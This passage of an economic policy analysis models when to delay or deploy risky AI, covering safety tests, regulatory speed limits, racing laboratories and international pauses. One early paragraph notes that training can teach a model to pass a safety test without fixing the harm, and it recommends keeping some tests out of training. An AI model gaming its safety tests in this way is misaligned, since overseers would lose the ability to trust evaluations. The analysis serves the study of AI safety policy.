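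The company will underestimate the remaining risk if its repairs work less well than it believes. If it believes its mitigation rate is 0.20 but its engineers have achieved nothing, the same 3.6 years of silence leave a 17 per cent chance of harm, about twice what the company thinks. The silence is evidence of safety in either case, but the company also counts on a reduction in risk that never happened.

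Some changes remove the signs of a harm without removing the harm itself. A developer that trains its model not to fail a certain test may make the model safer or may only teach it to pass. Suppose half of the apparent repairs only hide the harm, and that nobody can detect or repair it afterwards. After 3.6 years without a warning sign, the chance that the system is harmful is then 14 per cent, compared with 8 per cent if every repair were real. It never falls below 8.8 per cent, so a company that insisted on reaching 8 per cent would wait for ever. A company that didn't know about the problem would deploy too soon. Developers can reduce this problem by keeping some tests out of training and using them only to check the result.

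Learning can also make repairs faster. Suppose a system has one serious fault, with ten equally likely candidates, and a team could repair it at a rate of 0.40 a year if it knew which one it was. If the team divides its effort equally among all ten, the real fault gets a tenth of the work and takes 25 years to repair on average. If the team instead spends a year finding the fault and then works only on that one, the whole job takes 3.5 years on average. The team should therefore do no repairs in the first year, even though the danger does not fall during that time.

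An alarm that reveals the cause is therefore much more useful than one that only shows something is wrong. In the earlier example, an alarm leads to a wait of 7.9 years. If the alarm also helps the engineers find the cause, and so doubles the mitigation rate to 0.40, the wait falls to 4.8 years.

### Bostrom's model of repeated safety tests

Bostrom adds learning to the model with phases, in which safety work speeds up once researchers can study the finished system. The developer does not know how likely a launch is to cause a catastrophe. The initial risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent, and safety work lowers it over time, whatever its starting level.

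Once the system exists, the developer runs a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another 20 per cent. The system's chance of failing each test equals its current risk of catastrophe, so a system with a 30 per cent risk fails 30 per cent of the time. After each result, the developer updates its estimate and can launch or keep working. Bostrom ties the tests to progress because developing good tests is part of safety work. The tests can separate terrible systems from tolerable ones, but they barely distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one.

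The seven levels average 50 per cent. If the system already exists, safety work has lowered this average to 40 per cent by the time of the first test. The estimate then falls to 24 per cent if the system passes and rises to 64 per cent if it fails. Because a pass has a 60 per cent chance, the test spreads the estimates out but leaves their average at 40 per cent. Here too, the reduction in the average comes from the safety work.

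Bostrom compares the best use of these tests with the best fixed pause for a developer that has no tests. The table shows five of his eight scenarios. In all five, safety work is rapid for the first 1.3 years after the system exists. The second column gives the speed of safety work before the system exists and for five years after the rapid period.

| Years until the system exists | Yearly fall in risk in slower periods | Best fixed pause without tests (years) | Average pause with tests (years) | Average risk at launch without tests | Average risk at launch with tests |
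|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 3.9 | 5.1 | 22.9% | 20.6% |
| 0 | 10% | 6.3 | 4.2 | 15.4% | 16.9% |
| 5 | 5% | 1.3 | 3.2 | 20.2% | 17.3% |
| 5 | 10% | 1.5 | 3.0 | 15.1% | 11.5% |
| 20 | 10% | 0.3 | 0.25 | 4.2% | 4.2% |

Testing makes the average pause longer in some scenarios and shorter in others. In the second row it also raises the average risk at launch. Without tests, the developer has to wait 6.3 years in case the system is dangerous. With tests, it waits an average of 1.6 years if the system's risk started at 1 per cent and 6.1 years if it started at 99 per cent. People get the benefits of the safe systems years earlier, and on Bostrom's assumptions this outweighs the slightly higher risk. A regulator who judged the tests only by the risk at launch would wrongly conclude that they had failed.

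The overall gains are small, at most 3.6 per cent of the value that the developer is trying to maximise, partly because the tests are rare and crude. In the first row's scenario, the developer gets only about four results in the first six years. Bostrom also leaves out the benefit of learning what to repair, so a test in this model can show that a system is dangerous but not why. More frequent tests that identified faults could be worth much more.

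The policy allows some launches at risks that would alarm many readers. In the first row's scenario, a system that starts with a 99 per cent risk waits 8.9 years on average, but after that long its risk is still about 38 per cent. The policy allows this because, like the rest of the paper, it counts only people alive now. After Bostrom posted the paper online, one reader recoded the basic timing model on the assumption that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations, and judged the results very sensitive to this change. A developer with such values would presumably wait longer after a failed test.

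Bostrom adds that all this requires decision-makers to let the results affect the launch, which a company that has promised investors a release date may not do.

### When learning needs scale and repair needs restraint

Waiting helps with both learning and repair as long as the company can detect warning signs without releasing the system. Some faults are too rare to find reliably this way. If a fault appears once in a million uses, a thousand testers who each use the system 100 times a year have about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it within a year. A million such users would see it about 100 times in a year. But if releasing the system to a million users makes it harder to repair, the company has to choose between a better chance of finding the fault and an easier repair.

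The example with alarms illustrates this trade-off. Suppose the company hears no alarms unless it runs a small trial, which brings them at the earlier rate of 0.20 a year. If the trial leaves the mitigation rate at 0.20, it raises the value of the best plan from 11.5 to 13.2, leaving aside the small gains and losses from the trial itself. If the trial slows repairs, the plan is worth less, but with these numbers the trial is still worth running unless it cuts the mitigation rate to about 0.10, half its original level, or lower.

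People can often learn from large-scale use without losing the ability to fix the problems they find, because what they learn depends mostly on the number and variety of uses, while their ability to fix problems depends on who controls the system. When learning requires scale, the company should therefore look for a form of release that adds users without giving up control, such as hosting a model instead of publishing its files.

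Regulators can also choose which sectors adopt the technology first. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest experiments in a few sectors as a subject for later research, since early adoption could increase the risk or help people learn. They do analyse a related policy, a "regulatory sandbox", in which sectors with low potential damage may adopt freely while the others wait until a set date. In their model, the sandbox is meant to correct the order of adoption, because firms ignore part of the damage they cause and may start with a dangerous use if it is the most profitable. If people also learn from use, a sandbox lets them learn from mistakes that do little damage. The lessons may not carry over to other sectors, though. A hospital would learn little about prescription errors from ten years of experience with AI in online shops.

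Learning from use is a poor strategy when the first warning is the catastrophe itself. In Gans's model, people see the damage in the first year and stop in the second, which assumes that they are still able to stop. For a permanent loss of control over AI, developers have to rely on near misses and on tests that provoke the behaviour under safe conditions. If the danger is too rare or too well hidden to appear in either, wider use would reveal it only when the harm occurs, and developers can't observe whether their fixes work.

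Some mitigation also has to come before anyone knows whether the harm is real. Gans gives the example of AI that can forge historical documents and recordings convincingly. A public archive that stamps today's records with a date nobody can alter would let people recognise later forgeries. But it has to be built before the forgeries appear, when nobody yet knows whether they will become a serious problem, because people building it afterwards could not be sure which records were genuine.

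## Speed limits on a technology and rivals who do not wait

The best waits in the earlier examples are based on all the harm that a technology does. A company that bears only part of that harm will want to deploy sooner. In the example where deployment cuts the mitigation rate to 0.05 a year, the best wait is 6.6 years. A company that keeps all the benefit but pays for only a quarter of the damage has a deployment threshold of 20 per cent instead of 8, and it deploys after 2.0 years. Its plan is worth 9.0 units to society instead of 11.5. If it pays for only a tenth of the damage, it deploys after three months.

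Koh and Sanguanmoo ask how a regulator should restrain such a firm when the firm may also know more about the technology than the regulator does. They assume that the firm's payoff is an increasing, convex function of society's. This means that the firm prefers gains to losses, as society does, but gives relatively less weight to losses or relatively more to very large gains. This assumption covers both a firm that escapes part of the damage and one that would take over a market if its technology succeeded.

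### Capping a firm at the regulator's own path

The regulator first works out what technology level it would choose at each date if it ran the firm itself, using only the information it has. That level depends on the news that has arrived by then. The regulator then sets an *adaptive speed limit*, which lets the firm choose any level up to that one and imposes a prohibitive penalty for going above it. The cap rises after reassuring news and stays where it is after worrying news.

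Koh and Sanguanmoo's Theorem 1 states that no other rule that sets charges according to the firm's path gives society a better worst-case guarantee than this one. The worst case is the worst outcome for society across every way the firm might learn and every payoff of the assumed kind.

The proof first shows that if the firm knows nothing the regulator doesn't, no rule can beat the path the regulator would choose itself. It then shows that society never does worse than that under the cap. A firm at the cap is following the regulator's path, while a firm below it must have some reason to hold back, such as bad results from its own tests. Since the firm takes harm less seriously than society does, any news bad enough to slow the firm is also bad enough for society to want it slower.

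The guarantee can block a beneficial release. In the earlier example with two dates, suppose the chance of harm is 42 per cent and the regulator expects no news. Release is worth 0.58 × 100 − 0.42 × 150 = −5, so the regulator sets the cap at zero. If the firm has secretly established whether the system is harmful, and would release it only if it is safe, society loses an expected gain of 58 under the cap. But the regulator cannot tell this firm from one that knows nothing and would release the system anyway because it pays for only a quarter of the damage, so the cap stops both.

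In practice, the regulator could reduce this loss by demanding the firm's test results and using them to set the cap. The theorem does not cover such exchanges of information. It also assumes a single firm, a level that the regulator can observe, and a penalty heavy enough that nobody breaks the cap.

Other rules offer the same guarantee. The regulator could order the firm to follow the cap's path exactly, or could pay it a bonus for reaching the cap. But if the firm's private tests went badly, the order would force it to continue and the bonus would encourage it to. The regulator would later regret either rule, because dropping it would leave society at least as well off with every possible firm and better off with some. A rule is *time-consistent* if no such improvement is ever available, whatever the firm has done so far. By Theorem 2, when the technology has a finite number of possible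 levels, the plain cap is the only time-consistent rule with the best guarantee (apart from payments that do not affect anyone's choices).

A regulator can therefore use the cap without binding itself in advance. But the theorem assumes that the regulator's aims stay the same, so it does not rule out a government raising the cap too early under pressure from industry.

### Whether the guarantee survives mitigation

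Koh and Sanguanmoo write that their results can incorporate mitigation "without difficulty". The regulator would solve its own problem again, this time accounting for the possibility that a harmful technology becomes beneficial at the mitigation rate, and would cap the firm at the new path. They give no proof of this in the main text or the appendix. Their proofs assume that the firm's path does not change the state of the technology. A central step compares a lower level with a higher one on the same date and treats the technology as the same in both cases. With mitigation, the technology may be safer by that date if the firm has gone slower.

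They would need to show that whenever a firm chooses to stay below the cap, society is at least as well off. This can be false even if repairs get harder with scale, as they assume. Suppose a system has a 15 per cent chance of being harmful and people can use it for two years. In a limited release, a beneficial system produces 1 unit of benefit a year and a harmful one produces 4 units of damage. A full release multiplies both by ten. Repairs during the first year have an 82 per cent chance of success if nobody uses the system, 80 per cent in a limited release, and zero in a full one. In the second year the firm releases the system fully. The firm values everything as society does, except that a success at full scale is worth 100 to the firm instead of 10, because it would dominate the market. With a discount factor of 0.9, the plans compare as follows.

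| Choice in the first year | Chance of harm in the second year | Value to society | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 2.7% | 7.79 | 86.6 |
| Limited release | 3.0% | 7.90 | 86.5 |
| Full release | 15% | 4.75 | 150.1 |

The regulator would choose a limited release, so it caps release at that level. Without the cap, the firm would release the system fully at once. With it, the firm releases nothing in the first year, because it values a slightly better chance of repair more than a year of limited use. Society gets 7.79 instead of the 7.90 it would get under the regulator's path. An order to follow that path exactly would secure 7.90 from every firm, so the cap no longer gives the best guarantee.

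The loss here is small, but the example contradicts the general claim. When mitigation is possible, going slower can make a harmful technology beneficial, which it cannot do in the original model. A firm may therefore hold back to improve its chance of a large payoff that matters far more to the firm than to society.

The claim does hold in a simpler case, where the firm bears a fixed share of the harm that is no larger than its fixed share of the benefits, and the regulator sets the whole path in advance because it expects no news. If repairs get harder with scale, a slower path always causes less harm. The firm chooses a slower path only if its share of the avoided harm outweighs the benefits it gives up, and society then gains even more because it avoids all of the harm. A full proof would also have to cover the case where news arrives, because going slower then changes what the regulator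 sees and therefore where it sets later caps.

Mitigation may instead speed up with scale, for example when users reveal faults. A firm that grows more slowly than the cap allows then delays repairs, and a cap cannot make it go faster. In the simpler case this is still harmless, because a faster path now brings more benefits, and the firm gives them up only to avoid harm that matters even more to society. Slow growth is a problem when firms pay for the harm but receive little of the benefit, a case that Koh and Sanguanmoo's assumption excludes.

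In the earlier case, deployment doubles the mitigation rate to 0.40 and the company should deploy at once. But if the company receives a quarter of the benefits and must pay for all the damage, it waits 5.2 years. The chance of harm falls to 10.6 per cent in that time, but it would have fallen to 3.7 per cent if the technology had been in use. The delay lowers the value to society from 16.7 to 14.5. The regulator would need a different tool, such as sharing the company's liability during a supervised trial.

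### What the proposals of 2026 would limit

A speed limit needs a measure of the technology level that a regulator can observe and a firm cannot easily manipulate. The 2026 proposals for slowing frontier AI differ widely in what they would measure.

In August the AI Futures Project set out four options, running roughly from the easiest to the hardest to carry out. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving the most advanced models, including those that a company uses only internally. A regulator could enforce it by making companies spend all their computing power on serving customers. The other options, with the group's example numbers as Gan reports them, are to

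- reserve at least 70 per cent of computing power for customers and 25 per cent for published safety research
- make companies do their AI research with models that are nine months old
- have outside assessors cap each company's existential risk at 1 per cent a month.

Shares of computing power are relatively easy to audit, but they control the level only loosely. The example leaves 5 per cent for capability research, a tenth of the usual share in Gan's scenario. Because research in that scenario has diminishing returns, it would still run at about a third of its usual speed, and a better algorithm could speed it up again. The risk cap is much closer to what matters, and it loosens by itself when mitigation succeeds. But it requires assessors to estimate a probability that nobody has measured, and three companies that each stayed at the limit for a year would together run a 30 per cent risk.

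The group's longer plan, published in July, would delay superintelligence to 2040 so that the world is ready for it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). According to Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. In November, the AI Futures Project followed its August options with a proposal to move computing power to other uses, and called verified disclosures of how companies use computing power "a promising first step".

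Amodei asked for more time for safety work in a September essay and made more specific proposals in November. Amodei wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training, but opposes a general pause. The proposals would also have developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

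By Gan's figures, a developer that continued its usual safety work during such a wait might reduce later hazard by roughly 16 to 22 per cent, and one that put all its computing power into safety might reduce it by roughly 37 to 50 per cent. Several such waits would reduce the hazard further. The evaluators could matter as much as the wait, because they would let others see what a company has built before the company sells it.

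OpenAI's proposal of 30 November comes closest to an adaptive speed limit. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory could pass each limit only after showing it had adequate safeguards. Laboratories would therefore use the time gained to build those safeguards, and the pace of AI development would depend on how quickly they did so.

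OpenAI's suggested yardstick is *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight on average (using the geometric mean), its perplexity is 8. A better model has a lower perplexity. The measure is attractive for a cap because it is a single number that developers already track.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate. Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). These are serious objections to using perplexity alone. Two models can predict text equally well even if one has had much more training in working on a computer for days without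 supervision. A cap on perplexity would treat them as equals and give companies a strong reason to focus on training that the cap does not measure.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, would wait for evidence before slowing AI. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* proposes that the government identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed a threshold would face incentives to move resources to other work, such as serving customers and developing applications. IFP stresses that slowing AI could delay economic growth and cures for diseases. It also finds that there is little understanding of how much automated research will speed up progress, or how dangerous it will be. It still favours some preparation now, partly because a political backlash might otherwise produce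 cruder measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

Other critics doubt the motives behind a slowdown or its effects. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) cites Cory Doctorow and Ben Horowitz, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

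Which companies a rule restrains most depends on its design. A cap on the technology level restrains the leading companies most, since a newcomer can develop freely until it reaches the cap. Audits and licences that apply to everyone are harder on small companies, which have fewer customers to spread the cost over. Another objection to delay is that a company or country that slows down will lose its place to one that doesn't.

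### Laboratories that race each other

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much competition speeds up three equal laboratories in the takeoff scenario described earlier. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three, and arriving early improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize. Gan asks how much another month of delay would have to reduce the cumulative hazard before a laboratory would accept the delay.

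If one rule bound all three laboratories, they would accept a month's delay for a risk reduction of 0.0025, which just makes up for receiving their profits later. A laboratory on its own requires a reduction of 0.083. It counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, which raises the required reduction to 0.0075. The remaining 0.075 comes from the fear of losing the prize. In the model, racing laboratories finish in 18 months with a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe, while under the common rule they take 69 months with a 6 per cent risk.

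In Gan's model, impatience and shared harm could not by themselves explain such a fast race. Without the contest, the laboratories would take 55 months and run a 12 per cent risk. But Gan chose the strength of the contest to produce the assumed speed, so the model does not prove that the prize drives real laboratories.

One laboratory slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule. With Gan's numbers, rivals do not react if one laboratory slows down slightly, but they would speed up if the prize were smaller compared with everything else they stand to lose. Racing also cancels part of the benefit of any progress in safety. If each month of safety research achieved 25 per cent more, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 per cent at an unchanged speed, but only to 66 per cent once the laboratories responded by moving faster.

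For the same reason, Gan expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, to have little effect on their pace. It commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed.

Complete openness would end this race. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in the model all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Even a short lag or some private research would bring back part of the race. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the published findings to catch up.

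### When rivals restrain themselves

Fudenberg and Koh ask whether two firms could hold back without government intervention. In their model, a firm can develop at a maximum speed of 1, and a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate s. If the leading firm's capability exceeds the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own progress and falls at rate β with its rival's.

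The outcome depends on the hazard η that the firms would face in a race, which Fudenberg and Koh average in a way that allows for its growth:

- below (1 − s)(α − β), the firms race and cannot sustain joint restraint
- above (1 − s)α, restraint is stable and an all-out race is not
- in between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

With s = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would prefer that they both slow down, but a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up about 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had raced from the start, so it races too. If the firms start too far above the safety threshold, the leader may also race for ever, because safety would take too long to catch up.

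Faster safety progress makes restraint easier. At s = 0.9 the boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because firms that stay at the threshold can develop almost as fast as they would in a race. Gan finds that better safety research speeds up a race, but Gan's laboratories each choose a fixed share of computing power at the start, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see each other's progress and respond to it.

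The firms restrain themselves only because the disaster would ruin them. If most of the harm falls on other people, as it might with fraud or attacks on hospitals, the risk to the firms' own profits may be too low to stop a race, however bad the outcome is for society.

Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm can build up a lead in its own laboratory before its rival sees anything. In the intermediate range, restraint lasts only if the lag between developing a model and revealing it is short enough. With the numbers above and a constant hazard, raising the hazard from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the longest lag that still allows restraint about seven times as long. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators inside the companies could shorten the lag, which supports that part of Amodei's plan.

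### When a rival country continues

A leading country that pauses alone has limited time before a follower overtakes it. Gan considers a follower that is six months behind and initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from copying the leader. When the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up. It would need six if all its progress came from its own research.

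The table gives the probability that either country causes a catastrophe. In the middle column, the first country to finish the takeoff period ends the danger from both, perhaps by using its AI to defend against the other's. In the last column, the slower country also finishes its development and adds its own risk.

| Policy | Risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Risk if both countries finish |
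|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Leader gives 5% of computing power to capability research and 25% to safety | 41% | 86% |
| Leader follows a monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Leader does AI research with older models | 87% | 97% |
| Both pause for 24 months and do safety research | 7% | 79% |

A pause by the leader alone is therefore worth a lot if finishing first makes everyone safe, and very little otherwise. Whether finishing first does make everyone safe is the most important assumption in the model, and there is hardly any evidence on it. The leader's safety research helps much more if the follower adopts it. If the follower adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the 94 per cent figure would fall to 47 per cent.

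Rules that reduce risk at home can increase it globally. A risk ceiling and a requirement to use older research models both slow the leader late in the takeoff period, so the follower catches up and the world has two very dangerous programmes instead of one.

An agreement reduces the risk mainly by allowing a longer pause. If both countries stop for 12 months, the risk in the middle column is 27 per cent, only slightly lower than the 29 per cent after the leader's pause alone. It falls to 7 per cent if they stop for 24 months and 2.3 per cent if they stop for 36.

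But the agreement also becomes more fragile with time. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats can advance faster the later it starts. If the follower started at the beginning of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up in secret. After one year of the pause it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. Deterring cheating takes more and more monitoring, and under Gan's condition, this must not cost either country more than it gains from cooperating. With invented values for the cost of monitoring and the gains from cooperating, the agreement can last until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to nearly 32 months, and if the cost doubles, the countries never agree.

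If the countries also commit to equal safety research and verify it, cooperation becomes more valuable and can last until month 25.5. Closer rivals have less time. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement could start at the original cost of monitoring.

Each side must also be willing to resume development if it catches the other cheating. Under the risks assumed in the takeoff scenario, a race at the start would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower win, so its threat to resume is not credible for the first six months. At the original monitoring cost, the agreement then works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. The AI Futures Project's plan requires a five-year pause, so it would need much cheaper monitoring, a faster response to cheating or slower growth in computing power.

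### Withholding a model that others can replace

If a laboratory withholds a finished model, a sophisticated attacker in Commey's baseline has a 61 per cent chance of obtaining an adequate substitute within a year, and an ordinary defender has a 50 per cent chance. Publishing the model would therefore raise access after a year by 39 percentage points for these attackers and by 50 for defenders. If the model is equally useful to both, withholding it takes more access away from defenders than from the attackers of greatest concern.

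This holds whenever attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, but it is not enough to decide whether the laboratory should publish. Opportunistic attackers, who have few other ways to get such a model, gain almost the full 100 points from publication. A model may also be more useful for attack than for defence, and the laboratory cannot take it back once it is published.

Commey compares four options: continued control, early access for selected defenders followed by publication, immediate publication with safeguards, and nearly unrestricted publication. Early access for 1.72 years does best in the baseline. That is close to the two-year maximum Commey allows, and Commey warns against reading it as a recommendation. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate publication with safeguards is best in 44 per cent, early access in 31 per cent, continued control in 18 per cent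 and nearly unrestricted publication in 7 per cent. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend on the ranges Commey chose. With wider ranges, continued control is best in 32 per cent.

Continued control works best when misuse by opportunistic attackers would be severe and sophisticated attackers are slow to find a substitute. Faster substitution favours publication only if defenders can quickly turn access into working protection, and if many independent defenders achieve more than a selected few. A laboratory considering a delay would need to estimate these speeds separately for each group, because a year's delay does more harm than good if attackers find a substitute while defenders are still waiting for access.
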